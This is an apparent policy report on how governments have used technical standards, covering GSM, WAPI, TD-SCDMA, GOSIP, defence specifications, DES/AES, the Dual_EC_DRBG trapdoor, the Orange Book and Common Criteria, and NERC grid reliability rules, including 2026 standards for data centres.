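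The operators made the second commitment on 7 September 1987, when 15 of them from 13 countries signed a memorandum in Copenhagen promising to build their next networks to the common standard and open them in 1991. Ericsson's *All agreed* explains that the promise to use the standard created a market manufacturers could plan for, and that the date gave the work momentum. Stephen Temple, a British official who worked on the memorandum, similarly writes in *GSM MOU* (2007) that coordinated purchasing persuaded suppliers to invest in turning the technology into products. Operators signed ten contracts for network equipment in autumn 1988.

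Hillebrand's *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development* (2007) dates the first commercial GSM networks to 1992, a year later than promised. The number of users then grew from 1 million in 1993 to 10 million in 1995, 100 million in 1998 and 2 billion in 2006. In 1993, Australia's Telstra became the first operator outside Europe to sign the GSM memorandum. By the end of 2003, GSM had 970.8 million users, or 73% of the world's digital mobile users, against 13.6% for its American rival CDMA, according to industry figures published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site.

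It is less clear how much of this was a victory for European industry over foreign competitors. Foreign companies could supply GSM equipment, and some held important patents. The committee tried to stop any single patent holder from blocking the standard. *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure* (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2000) found that the finished version still contained many "essential" patents, which every GSM product had to use. Motorola, an American company, was among the largest holders. Temple says that the memorandum was meant to put companies on equal terms over patents and did not entirely succeed, although the main European suppliers shared the technology by licensing patents to each other.

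The US government did not choose a national standard for digital mobile networks, and operators there adopted three different systems. Europe gained scale by choosing a standard early, while the American market was more fragmented. But the lack of a national standard also gave American operators a chance to show that CDMA worked, and the third generation of mobile networks, including Europe's, used CDMA techniques.

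### WAPI

WAPI is a Chinese method of securing wireless computer networks. In 2001 China's Ministry of Information Industry announced a plan for national wireless standards and formed a drafting group, which was to have 26 members. The members included state research institutes and the companies Huawei, Lenovo and Founder. The ministry also appointed two of its own officials as liaisons. China published the resulting national standards in May 2003, according to *WAPI* (Gao, 2008).

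In November 2003, a decree banned the production, import and sale of wireless network equipment that did not comply with WAPI. The ban was set to start on 1 December, but the authorities soon extended the deadline for foreign companies to 1 June 2004. The government treated the encryption algorithm as a state secret and gave it to only eleven Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers had to reach a production agreement with one of these companies, many of which were their competitors.

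China's stated reason was security. Early versions of Wi-Fi, which was already in general use, did have serious flaws, and the engineering association IEEE admitted that its Wi-Fi standards needed better protection. IEEE was already writing an improved version, 802.11i, and offered to incorporate WAPI into it. *China's WAPI Policy* (Cromer, 2005) finds it unclear whether WAPI was more secure than Wi-Fi, while Gao considers it stronger than the methods in mainstream use at the time. Even if Gao is right, better security did not require giving eleven domestic companies control over everyone else's access, and that part of the policy is much easier to explain as an attempt to gain industrial advantage.

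Foreign companies refused to cooperate. Broadcom, then the largest maker of wireless network chips, feared it would have to disclose its technology, and Intel announced in April 2004 that it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI. The US commerce secretary, secretary of state and trade representative jointly wrote to two Chinese vice-premiers. Chinese manufacturers had few substitutes to offer. Only Founder had certified WAPI products, and ministry officials told Gao that Founder's access points were incompatible with existing Wi-Fi and too expensive to make.

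On 21 April 2004 China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise the standard with comments from foreign companies and take part in international work on wireless encryption, according to the US trade representative's office (USTR). Gao reports that, in return, the United States promised to ease some restrictions on high-technology exports.

China then tried two other ways to promote WAPI. In December 2005 three government bodies ordered public buyers to give priority to domestic wireless technology. WTO rules were less of an obstacle to this order because China had not joined the separate agreement on government purchasing. China also asked ISO and IEC to make WAPI an international standard. Three of China's five representatives missed a November 2004 meeting in Florida because the United States had refused them visas, and China accused Washington of helping the rival 802.11i. China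 Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* reported that only eight of 25 ISO members supported WAPI in the 2006 vote. Opponents objected that outsiders had no part in developing it and that China had released too little information, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (2006).

Whether WAPI failed depends partly on what it was for. Breznitz and Murphree (2013), in *The Rise of China in Technology Standards*, conclude from documents and more than sixty interviews that China's home-grown standards have mostly failed in the market but have helped Chinese manufacturers negotiate lower royalties. Suppose a factory sells a disc player for $40 and spends $28 on parts and labour and $10 on foreign patent royalties, leaving a profit of $2. If the patent holders accept $7 because of the threat of a rival Chinese format, the profit rises to $5,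 even if the factory never makes a player in that format. But royalties on ageing technology often fall anyway, so it is hard to say how much of any reduction is due to the threat.

### TD-SCDMA

TD-SCDMA, a standard for third-generation mobile phones, had a better start than WAPI because it had international approval before China had to decide what to do with it at home. Datang, a Chinese state-owned equipment maker, developed it with the German company Siemens. In 2000 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, accepted it as one of several third-generation standards.

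At the April 2004 talks on WAPI, China also promised that its mobile operators could choose their own third-generation standard. But when the government issued licences in January 2009, it tied each one to a standard. It assigned TD-SCDMA, the least tested technology, to China Mobile, which had more than 400 million subscribers and was the operator best able to support it. China Mobile's two smaller rivals received foreign designs.

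China Mobile built the network, but the standard gained no significant market outside China, and foreign companies owned most of the patents in it, according to Breznitz and Murphree. Chinese users also had to wait for third-generation service, as China issued its licences more than two years after networks elsewhere passed 100 million users in 2006.

Defenders of the policy say it gave Chinese companies experience they used in TD-LTE, a version of the fourth-generation standard that operators in other countries have also adopted. That is plausible, but companies such as Huawei were learning at the same time by selling GSM and other foreign-designed equipment abroad, so the benefit of TD-SCDMA is only what it added to that experience.

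### GOSIP

The US government's attempt to move its agencies to a new networking standard had a weaker industrial motive. In the 1970s, computers from different makers could rarely exchange data, and IBM's networking system was widely used. In 1977, ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards that any manufacturer could use. European governments liked OSI partly because it would help their computer companies compete with IBM. The US government mainly wanted its agencies to be able to buy from several suppliers.

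In August 1988 the US standards agency (now NIST) issued the Government Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) Profile, or GOSIP. From August 1990 federal agencies buying new networking products had to ask for OSI wherever it covered the functions they needed. They could buy other products as well, and could waive the rule in some circumstances.

By then TCP/IP, the set of rules on which the internet still runs, was already in use. The Department of Defense had funded the research that produced it, and the department's ARPANET network had switched to it on 1 January 1983. The University of California at Berkeley distributed TCP/IP with its version of the Unix operating system, so many universities and computer makers had working software at little cost. OSI products arrived later, and their users had fewer people to connect to. An agency could comply with GOSIP by buying OSI software and then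 keep using TCP/IP. NIST dropped the requirement in 1995.

The US government had supported both OSI and TCP/IP. Its rule requiring agencies to buy OSI products failed to establish OSI, while TCP/IP, which came from research the government funded, became the dominant standard. The Defense Department had also made the switch to TCP/IP on ARPANET compulsory, but it controlled that network and already had the software it needed.

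### What separated success from failure

| | Rival already in use | Who had committed to buy | Terms for foreign companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | Incompatible analogue networks | 15 operators in 13 countries | Could supply equipment, but had to negotiate over patents | Adopted in most of the world |
| WAPI | Wi-Fi | Nobody before the mandate | Had to work through one of eleven Chinese companies | Mandate suspended before full enforcement |
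| TD-SCDMA | Two foreign third-generation designs | China Mobile, under its licence | Could take part, and held most patents | Used in China, hardly elsewhere |
| GOSIP | TCP/IP | Federal agencies, with exceptions | Open to all | Requirement dropped |

Timing fits the results best. GSM's sponsors chose a standard before anyone had a large digital network to protect, whereas the others faced lock-in because people were already using rivals. But an early start was not enough for OSI. Its committees began work six years before ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, yet there were still too few OSI products on sale when it mattered.

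Prior agreement in the industry helped only when it came with commitments to buy. OSI had wide support from manufacturers and governments, but supporting a standard in a committee did not oblige anyone to buy it. The GSM memorandum was an agreement among customers that set a date. Outside China, WAPI had neither industry support of the kind OSI had nor an agreement among customers.

Large buyers had limited power to make a standard succeed. China was an enormous market but could not make WAPI work without foreign chips. China Mobile was large enough to keep TD-SCDMA going at home but could not create demand for it abroad. The US government was a big customer for computers, but universities and companies also bought networks, and most had no reason to follow GOSIP.

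Openness to foreign companies seems necessary for a standard to succeed abroad, though OSI was open and still failed. Because GSM was open, an Australian or Chinese operator could buy from several suppliers. WAPI's secrecy gave foreign companies a reason to resist it and ISO members a reason to vote against it.

Friesenbichler (2013) is similarly cautious in *Intervention versus Inter-Platform Competition*. He writes that a standard can work as industrial policy if governments set it before an alternative exists, companies agree and can together create a large enough market, and the standard neither favours firms of a particular size nor locks consumers in through switching costs. He finds that these conditions leave little room for active policy, and that attempts to repeat GSM's growth with another standard had failed. It is not possible to tell from four famous cases which condition matters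 most, since GSM had nearly all the advantages at once.

### How the three powers have changed course

The United States, the EU and China have all since given their governments a more deliberate role in standards, though their starting points differed.

China has given companies a larger role in setting standards while keeping state control. Its National Standardization Development Outline of October 2021 called for the government, which had previously led, and the market to play equal roles in supplying standards. It also set a target of writing each national standard in less than 18 months. China aims to align at least 85% of its national standards with international ones, although its rate of adoption had fallen since 2008. Chinese companies can join international standards committees, while the government also translates Chinese standards and encourages countries in its Belt and Road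 infrastructure programme to adopt them.

The EU has become more wary of outsiders. In its strategy of February 2022, the Commission complained that ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, gave some corporate interests too much voting power. ETSI has many members from outside Europe, and larger companies have more votes. The EU then changed its rules so that only delegates of European national standards bodies could take certain decisions on standards that the Commission had requested. The October 2026 proposal to limit non-EU organisations in sensitive fields goes further. It carries a risk, because foreign companies' participation helped GSM to spread.

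Under the United States' national standards strategy of May 2023, the private sector kept the lead, but the government promised more research money, more officials on committees, training for standards experts and protection of the process against political influence. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more openly competitive, directing officials to use international standards bodies to counter Chinese influence over AI rules.

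### Who directs China's delegates?

American officials accuse China of pushing state positions through committees that should decide on technical merit. If Chinese delegates do vote as the state instructs, ten Chinese companies on a committee are in effect one member with ten votes, and rules against dominance by a single interest would not work as intended.

The Chinese government's formal role varies between standards organisations. It holds China's vote in ISO and IEC, where the country's member is a government agency, the Standardization Administration of China. The American member is a private institute. In 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile phone standards, companies take part in their own names, so any direction from the Chinese government would have to be informal.

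Breznitz and Murphree warned against treating China as a single-minded actor. They found that ministries fought each other and often undermined the Chinese standards they were meant to promote. But they also found that people in China accepted a large state role as normal, and that the important decisions were made outside the formal votes in domestic committees. They conducted their interviews in 2012, before Xi Jinping's government tightened the Communist Party's hold on private companies.

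A dispute over 5G offers evidence on both sides of the debate about whether Chinese companies vote together on technical standards. In 2016 Lenovo backed a method of correcting transmission errors that competed with the one Huawei favoured, which is hard to reconcile with central instructions to vote together. When the story spread in China two years later, critics called Lenovo unpatriotic, and its founder had to defend the company in public. Fear of similar criticism may lead Chinese delegates to vote together even without instructions.

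Governments can also influence delegates with money, without giving them instructions. Chinese local governments pay companies bonuses for leading work on international standards, which rewards them for submitting proposals regardless of quality. There is therefore stronger evidence that governments use incentives and public pressure than that they order delegates how to vote, though private orders would leave little trace.

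## Standards set for defence

GOSIP failed partly because the US government was only one of many customers for computer networks. A government that buys weapons is usually the main customer and sometimes the only one, so suppliers have to take its specifications seriously. Armed forces have used this position to write standards for much of what they buy.

### Why armed forces write standards

Armies set standards partly to make repairs easier. Mechanics can build one working truck from two damaged ones only if the parts are interchangeable, and a depot needs fewer spares if every truck takes the same filter. Allies also want their equipment to work together. If two armies' rifles fire the same cartridge, each army can supply the other, so NATO members have agreed on common types of ammunition. Both are coordination problems like that of the charging plugs. A commander can order everyone in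 one army to use the same standard, but allies have to negotiate.

Secrecy is another reason for governments to set defence standards themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own communications. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, explain that even general knowledge of an encryption device's design could help an enemy. The NSA's own experts, rather than an open committee, therefore decided what to build. They gave companies detailed instructions and made them keep the work secret.

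Detailed instructions also give the buyer control over its suppliers, who cannot change a part or a material to save money without asking. This control is expensive because a company that cannot sell a product to anyone else will charge the government the full cost of developing it.

### Perry's turn to commercial standards

By 1994 the US Department of Defense had more than 30,000 specifications of its own. According to Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996), these specifications led to $300 hammers and 700-page contracts for chocolate-chip cookies.

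In the memorandum *Specifications & Standards* of 29 June 1994, the US defence secretary, William Perry, changed how the Department of Defense specified what it bought. Buyers now had to describe the performance they needed or, where that was impractical, use a private standard. They could use a military specification only "as a last resort", with a waiver that lasted no more than two years. Perry exempted repeat orders for items already in stock, and let the director of the navy's nuclear propulsion programme keep choosing specifications for its reactors.

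Perry's reasons were mainly economic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*, he argued that military specifications had isolated the defence industry from the rest of American business, raising costs and leaving weapons with older technology than new commercial products had.

GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) reported that the US Department of Defense had been trying for more than 20 years to rely less on its own specifications, with modest success. Defense Secretary William Perry required anyone who wanted to use a military specification to get permission. The department expected to save nearly $1 billion a year. In January 1996 Perry extended the reform to existing contracts, and the department's *DoD Announces Single Process Initiative Policy* (1996) describes this as a change made to whole factories at a time.

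Under Perry's 1994 memorandum, the government was to keep control of functional and performance requirements and leave the detailed design to contractors. Perry also told the services to replace some government testing and inspection with process controls and private standards. Private organisations took over much of the writing of standards and some of the testing. Perry warned that new standards would not be enough, because the demand for unusual equipment begins earlier, when officials decide what they need.

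### DES and AES

A cipher turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. Governments have conflicting interests in cipher standards. They want their own companies and agencies to have strong ciphers, but their intelligence services want to read what others encrypt.

In the mid-1970s NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, turned IBM's cipher Lucifer into the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with advice from the NSA. Two changes caused suspicion. The key shrank from 128 bits to 56, and nobody explained why the "S-boxes", the tables that a cipher uses to scramble data, had changed.

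A 56-bit key has 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values. A machine that tries a billion keys a second would take about 2.3 years to try them all, and a thousand such machines would take about 20 hours. Each extra bit doubles the search time, so the thousand machines would take about seven months to search every 64-bit key, and searching every 128-bit key would not be feasible.

The new S-boxes turned out to be an improvement. Years later, academic researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by studying how small changes in a message alter the result, and found that the new S-boxes protected DES against it. The short key is harder to justify. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) that he knew of no technical reason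 to cut the key from an initially proposed 64 bits to 56, and that the shorter key did not make DES any faster. The NSA had advocated the cut, and Felten thought it might be an early sign of the agency's mixed motives. NIST had no written record of the decision.

The NSA had visibly weakened DES but had also strengthened its S-boxes in a way outsiders could not yet understand. Without an explanation, they could not tell whether the S-box changes were an improvement or sabotage.

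NIST chose the successor differently, through a competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) that ran from 1997 to 2000. It invited cryptographers from any country to submit ciphers and look for flaws in each other's. Two Belgians designed the winner, Rijndael, whose shortest key has 128 bits. NIST still made the final choice, but competitors who wanted to win had good reason to publish any weakness they found in a rival's cipher. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who took part in the 2014 review, called the AES process a prime example of openness.

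### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST set some cryptographic standards without a competition. In 2006 it published four methods of generating the random numbers that computers need to make secret keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

This generator uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to a large number. The generator works roughly as follows:

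1. It holds a secret number, s.
2. It multiplies Q by s and releases most of the digits of the result as random output.
3. It multiplies P by s to get the secret number for the next round.

Suppose whoever chose the constants picked a number d and set P = dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d and sees one output can fill in the missing digits by trial and error, which gives her sQ. Multiplying this by d gives her the next secret number, since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP. She can then predict every later output, including other people's keys. To someone who does not know d, P and Q look like any other pair of points.

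On the smallest of the three curves in the standard, the generator left out only 16 of 256 bits, so the eavesdropper had at most 2^16, or 65,536, possibilities to try. Researchers showed in 2006 that leaving out so few bits also made the output slightly biased. NIST could have corrected this by discarding more bits, which would also have closed the trapdoor. According to Felten, the NSA said the correction was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

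NIST also knew about the trapdoor, which researchers had pointed out in 2005 while NIST and the NSA were working on a parallel standard in a private committee for the financial industry. NIST added a way for users to generate their own P and Q and prove that they had not picked d first. But NIST would validate a product only if it included the NSA's P and Q, so its testing programme spread the constants that had caused the worry.

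Nobody at NIST specialised in elliptic curves at the time, so staff relied on the NSA. The Department of Defense was already using the generator, and the committee wanted existing products to comply. When the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote about the trapdoor in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the generator.

Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden and published in September 2013 described an NSA programme to put weaknesses into commercial encryption and to influence standards. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator it had standardised. It withdrew its support in April 2014, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). The computer scientist Edward Felten considered it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a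 trapdoor in the generator. The documents are good evidence of a motive, but they do not prove that the agency kept the secret number needed to predict the generator's output.

FCW reports that few people used the generator, because experts had long distrusted it. Still, more than 50 NIST-validated products contained it, and some versions of a well-known cryptography library from the company RSA used it by default. NIST's reputation suffered more than the generator's use alone would explain, because companies around the world followed its standards voluntarily. According to the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, NIST concluded that its staff had asked whether there was a trapdoor when they should have asked whether to publish an algorithm that could have one.

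NIST then changed its procedures, and Kelsey (2015) lists the main measures in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*. NIST would credit NSA staff who helped write a document as authors, whereas before it had sometimes only thanked them. It would adopt NSA algorithms only after public review and analysis, and it would publish formal comments with a response to each. It would also keep better records and hire more cryptographers. NIST finalized its new procedures in March 2016 in a document with nine principles, including openness and global acceptability, according to FedScoop's *NIST ups transparency in new crypto standards*.

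None of this changed the 2002 law that directs NIST to consult agencies such as the NSA. NIST also promised to review the new procedures at least every five years, but as of August 2025, its publications page for *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016) listed only the 2016 edition. Kelsey, who worked on the random number standard at NIST, thought the procedural changes were mostly not enough to prevent a repeat. He put more hope in independent expertise and a different attitude towards the NSA. The history supports his view, because outsiders had found both flaws in time and NIST already had procedures for receiving their comments.

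### The Orange Book

The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or "Orange Book", were a graded test of computer security. They are the closest precedent for AI evaluation standards, because a security agency both wrote the test and ran it on commercial software.

In the 1960s, computers began to serve many users at once, which made it hard to keep classified information from users without security clearance. The US Air Force's transport command ran mostly unclassified flights and occasional secret ones, and it wanted to handle both on a single computer that people without clearance would also use. No existing system could do this safely. Experts who tried to break through a system's controls always succeeded. A panel estimated in 1972 that the resulting inefficiency cost the Air Force $100 million a year.

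At first the Pentagon paid contractors to develop secure systems. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, planned instead for computer makers to build security into their ordinary products and for the government to evaluate the results. Walker proposed putting the evaluation centre in the civilian National Bureau of Standards. MacKenzie and Pottinger recount that the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and threatened to go to the president to prevent this. The Department of Defense set up the centre inside the NSA in 1981, though Inman agreed that it should deal with industry more openly than the agency usually did.

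The centre published the Orange Book in August 1983, and the Department of Defense issued a revised edition in December 1985. It had seven classes:

| Class | Name | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | None. For products that qualified for no higher class |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can control who has access to their files |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Also tighter login controls, a record of what each user does, and no leftover data from deleted files in new ones |
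| B1 | Labeled security protection | Security labels on users and files, with access rules that users cannot override |
| B2 | Structured protection | Also a formal model of the security rules, on which the system's design is based |
| B3 | Security domains | Also a convincing argument that the specification fits the model |
| A1 | Verified design | Also a mathematical demonstration of this, using software that the centre had approved |

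The biggest step was from C2 to B1. In a C2 system, the owner of a file decides who may read it, while a B1 system enforces military rules whatever the owner wants. Someone with a Secret clearance cannot open a Top Secret file. A program reading a Top Secret file also cannot copy its contents into a Secret one. Otherwise, a malicious program could leak the information while a cleared user was running it.

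A1, the highest class, required a demonstration that the design was secure, but not that the finished program followed the design. The drafts had included a class A2 that covered the program as well. One early project suggested that a trained specialist could verify two to six lines of program a day, and fewer than 200 people had the skill. At that rate, the 10,000-line core of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, would have taken one specialist between 1,700 and 5,000 working days. Robert Boyer and J Moore, two leading experts on automated proof, called it nonsense to trust a program because of a proof about its design. Peter Neumann, a security researcher, answered that checking the design found the most serious mistakes, and that a company would have released several new versions before anyone finished proving the old one.

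### The same agency as author and examiner

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the most detailed account of how the evaluations went. Lipner reviewed drafts of the criteria and later managed a secure system at the computer maker DEC.

The NSA's centre was responsible for both the criteria and the evaluations, but mostly different people wrote the criteria and applied them. The writers came from the centre, from the government's research contractor MITRE and, in one case, from a computer company. They had worked on computer security together for years and understood one another's vocabulary. The evaluators, who came from government and its research contractors, had only the text to guide them. An early draft had named real systems as examples of each class, but the writers removed the examples before publication.

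In 1984, evaluators rated IBM's security product RACF C1, although the early draft had named it as a likely C2. RACF apparently missed the higher rating because it did not ensure that new files were free of old data. IBM's engineers thought this control would slow the system down too much. A competing product that had the control was rated C2.

Many disputes were about how to interpret the criteria. The C2 criteria required control over access to "named objects", such as files and programs. Companies and evaluators argued over whether these included the channels through which running programs exchange messages, and whether the login rules applied to operators who worked in the locked machine room. One evaluator wrote in 1988 that "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". Evaluators also began to demand extensive design documents for C2 and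 B1 products, although the Orange Book required little documentation in these classes. Companies hired people to write documents that their own developers did not use.

Whoever interpreted the text could therefore raise the threshold without changing the wording. The centre eventually set up a formal process for interpretations, but companies found it opaque and one-sided. But the evaluators could not reasonably vouch for a system they did not understand, and the companies' existing documents were often incomplete or out of date.

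Developing and evaluating a system for A1, the highest rating, took years. The System Development Corporation began work in 1984 on Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, and received an A1 rating for it in 1991 after five years of evaluation. DEC conceived an A1 system in 1981 and began full trials with customers in late 1989. By then the hardware was slow and expensive, and customers were moving from shared mainframes to individual workstations. Lipner cancelled the product in 1990 because he expected too few sales.

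Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP. If a secure system costs $15 million to develop and evaluate, 30 customers would each have to pay $500,000 to cover this, compared with $500 each for 30,000 customers. Government buyers often wrote strong security requirements into their tenders, then waived them when they saw cheaper, newer alternatives. This kept sales low and prices high. Export controls on the top classes further reduced the market.

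Many customers had no use for what the higher classes offered. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to their data than about secrecy, and they did not use military clearances. Even the Naval Research Laboratory found a military message system almost unusable when it applied the mandatory rules to it. John McLean, a researcher at the laboratory, argued in 1985 that a system could satisfy the main theorem of the underlying security model while relabelling every file at the lowest level of secrecy whenever a user made any request. Specialists disputed whether this refuted the model, but it weakened confidence that a system with a proof was secure.

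### "C2 by '92"

The centre had expected companies to start at C2 and move up quickly. By the end of 1991 it had completed only 24 evaluations in eight years, including repeat evaluations of new versions. In 1987 a government committee had responded to the shortage with a purchasing rule, under the slogan "C2 by '92", that required agencies processing national security information to use C2 systems.

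The rule increased supply, though later than the slogan promised. From 1992 to 1998 there were 52 more evaluations, of which 17 came in 1994 alone. Most large companies put their standard operating systems through C2, so buyers soon had difficulty finding a commercial system that had not been through it. Over the whole period from 1984 to 1998, Lipner's figures show how the 76 evaluations were distributed:

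| Class | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |

Government demand was thus enough to make companies add modest features to products they were selling anyway, but not to make them build the high-security systems that the Pentagon had started the programme to obtain.

A C2 rating could also mean less than a buyer might think. In the summer of 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only if the computer was not connected to a network and its floppy disk drive was disabled. Marvin Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's main contributors, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly for standalone computers. By the time the purchasing rule took effect, fewer and fewer people used standalone computers.

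### From ITSEC to the Common Criteria

The NSA's centre accepted only American companies' products. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands wrote their own criteria, and European governments then agreed on a common text, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). A company that wanted to sell in both the United States and Europe had to pay for two evaluations.

In ITSEC, the Europeans also rated security features separately from the evidence that they worked. Each higher class in the Orange Book had generally required both more features and stronger evidence, so a device with one function, such as a box that lets data flow in only one direction, could not get a high class however thoroughly somebody had checked it. But buyers lost a simple label. One of the people behind the Orange Book complained to MacKenzie and Pottinger that buyers could now pick and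 choose, and would "get hurt real bad".

In the 1990s the American and European governments merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, which largely follow the European structure. Lipner dates the signing to 1999. Seventeen countries were carrying out Common Criteria evaluations by 2015, and nine more accepted the results, so one evaluation could serve many markets.

Under this arrangement, private laboratories took over testing from the state. The company that wants a certificate pays a laboratory, and a government body licenses the laboratory, checks its report and issues the certificate. Governments still wrote the criteria, although they now did so jointly, and government buyers still enforced them by refusing products without a certificate. Industry gained slightly more influence over the threshold, since a company could often choose which security claims the laboratory would check.

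Capacity seems to be the main reason for the move to laboratories that charge fees. The NSA's centre completed about three evaluations a year in its first eight years, while a laboratory that earns fees can hire more staff when demand rises. Mutual recognition also made it less important for a country's own officials to do the testing. Charging fees creates a conflict of interest, because a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. Government checks on the reports limit this if the officials know enough to notice a weak evaluation.

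Even with private testing, evaluations still did little to make products harder to attack. In the early years of the Common Criteria, laboratories and governments still demanded extensive design documents. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better than others. Member governments eventually replaced broad examinations with narrow tests of specified features. In 2014 the US scheme stated that evaluating a general operating system as a whole, which had been the Orange Book's central purpose, did not improve security enough to justify the cost.

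Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, because it led researchers and companies to spend years on mandatory controls, formal models and documents that few customers wanted. He had cancelled one of the products the policy was meant to encourage, so he knows the market directly but also has a decision to defend. MacKenzie and Pottinger, who interviewed people on several sides, describe the same small market and slow evaluations. The best argument for the programme is that features such as access controls and audit records became common in ordinary operating systems. Lipner accepts that the programme encouraged this but leaves open whether companies would have added these features anyway.

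## Standards set for energy supply and financial stability

Under the Common Criteria, governments write the security tests and private laboratories run them. In electricity and finance, regulators have more often let a private body write the standard, then required companies to follow it. American states had earlier done the same with boilers, turning an engineering society's safety code into law. Such standards have usually become mandatory after a failure.

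### Power grids before and after the 2003 blackout

A power grid connects many companies' power stations and lines. When one line fails, its current moves to others, which may then overload and fail too. A company that neglects its lines therefore saves money but puts other companies' customers at risk.

The American electricity industry first relied on voluntary reliability standards. In 1968, three years after a blackout in the north-east, utilities founded a private organisation to write them, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). On 14 August 2003, another blackout affected about 50 million people in the Midwest, the north-east and the Canadian province of Ontario, according to *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), the order in which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) made the standards compulsory. American and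 Canadian investigators found that several organisations had caused the blackout by violating NERC's policies and standards, and recommended a law with penalties for violations.

Congress passed one in August 2005 as part of the Energy Policy Act, and FERC chose NERC as the drafting body the following year. The procedure works like this:

1. NERC's members draft a standard and vote on it, and NERC files it with FERC.
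2. FERC may approve the standard if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. It must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but makes up its own mind about effects on competition.
3. If FERC disapproves, it sends the standard back, and may set a deadline for a new version. It can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem. It does not write the text.
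4. Once FERC approves a standard, companies must follow it. NERC enforces it under FERC's supervision, and FERC can also act on its own.

NERC filed 107 standards in 2006. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of them but ordered NERC to significantly improve 56 of those 83. It left the other 24 pending until it had more information. Most companies already followed the faulty standards voluntarily, and rejecting them would have left no standard at all in the meantime.

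FERC was also wary of what an industry committee would produce on its own, and said that a standard must do more than reflect agreement around the "lowest common denominator". It therefore issued 735 directives and items of guidance on the standards by 2013, 433 of them in 2007 alone, and NERC had dealt with 60% of the total (NERC, 2013). FERC said in 2007 that NERC could answer a directive with a different solution if it showed that this would work at least as well. Even so, a regulator that issues hundreds of directives has a large influence on the text of the standards, though the unfinished 40% suggests that it does not control the pace of the work.

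After a blackout in Florida on 26 February 2008, the utility Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million to settle an investigation into possible violations of reliability rules. Troutman Energy Report's *FPL Accepts Largest Penalty Ever for Reliability Rules Violations* (2009) called this the largest such penalty up to then. Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009), the US Treasury and NERC received $10 million each, and the company could spend the other $5 million on improving its own part of the grid. NERC's share is awkward because NERC had taken part in the investigation.

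The general maximum civil penalty under the Federal Power Act was $1,584,648 per violation per day in early 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Civil penalties, as adjusted*. A single 30-day violation could therefore cost a company up to about $47.5 million.

### Data centres as a new risk to the grid

In July 2026, FERC again used its power to demand a standard, this time for "computational loads", such as AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines. These can change their demand for electricity almost instantly, which disturbs the voltage on the grid. NERC had reported that data centres in Virginia and Texas reacted to disturbances and made them worse.

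NERC was already working on reliability standards for data centres to its own timetable. National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026) explains that FERC made the timetable compulsory, with a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the first standards. FERC also told NERC to start registering data centres. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that grid operators had until then treated them mainly as ordinary customers.

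The draft standards passed NERC's ballot in October. They would cover computational loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). FERC thus acted in response to smaller incidents, without waiting for a blackout like the one in 2003. It could act quickly because the law, the drafting body and the penalties were already in place.

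### The smart-grid standards that FERC declined to adopt

Congress tried a similar division of labour for the "smart grid", a plan to let meters, power stations, appliances and control rooms exchange data. The United States had more than 3,200 electric utilities using equipment from hundreds of suppliers, and many of these devices could not communicate with each other. Without national standards, 51 state-level regulators might each have chosen a different system.

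The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 required NIST to coordinate work on the standards. FERC was to begin making them compulsory once it judged that NIST's work had led to "sufficient consensus", a term the Act did not define. NIST set up a panel of utilities, manufacturers and other interested parties. On 6 October 2010 it wrote to FERC that five families of IEC standards were ready for regulators to consider (NIST 2010). Two of the standards provide a common way of describing a power network so that different companies' software can exchange data about it.

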